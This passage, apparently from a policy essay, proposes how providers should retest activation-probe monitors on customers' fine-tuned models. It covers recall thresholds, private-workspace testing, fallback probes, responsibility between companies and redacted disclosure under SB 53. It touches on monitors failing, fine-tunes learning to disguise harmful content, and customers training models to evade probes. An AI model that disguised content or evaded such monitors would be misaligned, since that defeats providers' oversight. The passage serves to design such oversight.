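to the training compute for each harm. For a job with only 50 examples of the same length, the test would take about 12 times as much compute as the training. That is still a small amount in absolute terms, and the provider could postpone the test until the customer first uses the model, since many fine-tunes may never go into service.

The triggers are mostly the provider's own actions, such as finishing a training job or replacing a probe. A customer's traffic can also change while the model stays the same. The provider can check for this without reading confidential conversations by tracking how often the monitor raises an alarm and asking customers to report new uses. Recall can fall even if the alarm rate stays the same, so the six-monthly test is still needed. The test also lets the provider add attacks it didn't know about when the model first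 passed.

A minimum recall requirement needs a statistical rule, or a bad monitor could pass on a lucky sample. One rule would require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for recall to be at least 75%. With 250 harmful examples, a monitor would have to catch at least 200, and one with a true recall of 80% would pass only about half the time. With 1,000 examples, it would have to catch at least 776, and the same monitor would pass about 97% of the time. A company that wants few false failures needs a larger test or a better monitor.

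Customers may object that realistic harmless examples have to come from their own data. For a probe that reads prompts, the recall half of the test needs no customer data, because the provider can supply the harmful requests. The false-alarm half could run in a private workspace like Microsoft's, with the provider keeping the scores and version numbers but not the text. If a customer refuses this, the provider could use public examples from the same industry and record that the result is less certain.

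The fallback ensures that the provider acts on a failed test instead of only recording it. An honest insurer would reasonably object to losing its claims tool because the provider's probe was no longer reliable, and in most cases it could keep the tool. The provider could run the original probe on the base model alongside the insurer's version while it tries a new threshold, realignment or a refit. If a fifth of all traffic went to models that needed this, and the probe read a layer halfway through the base model, the extra computation would average about a tenth of a forward pass per exchange. This substitute is inadequate for a model that seems to have learned to disguise harmful content, so the provider should suspend that model.

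One company has to be responsible for keeping safeguards valid on fine-tuned models, and it should be the one that controls the weights and can stop serving the model. This is harder to decide in the cloud, where one company may own the base model and its probes while another hosts the fine-tunes. The owner may not want to share a secret probe with the host. But if the host already runs the probe on live traffic, testing reveals nothing more to it. If the host doesn't run the probe, those fine-tunes have no activation monitor, and neither company should imply that they do. State law doesn't settle which company is responsible, because a company that only hosts other companies' models is apparently not a frontier developer. The contract between the two should therefore name the company that does the testing.

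Disclosure raises the strongest secrecy objection, because attackers could use a public table showing that a probe works badly on insurance models to choose their targets. The provider can instead publish totals, such as 9,200 fine-tunes that passed, 700 that run with a substitute and 100 that it suspended, and give a regulator the results for each harm in confidence. SB 53 already has a workable rule for the published part. A developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Customers need less detail than the regulator. The insurer should know that its model needs extra protection, but not the probe's scores, which a hostile customer could use to train the next version to evade the probe.
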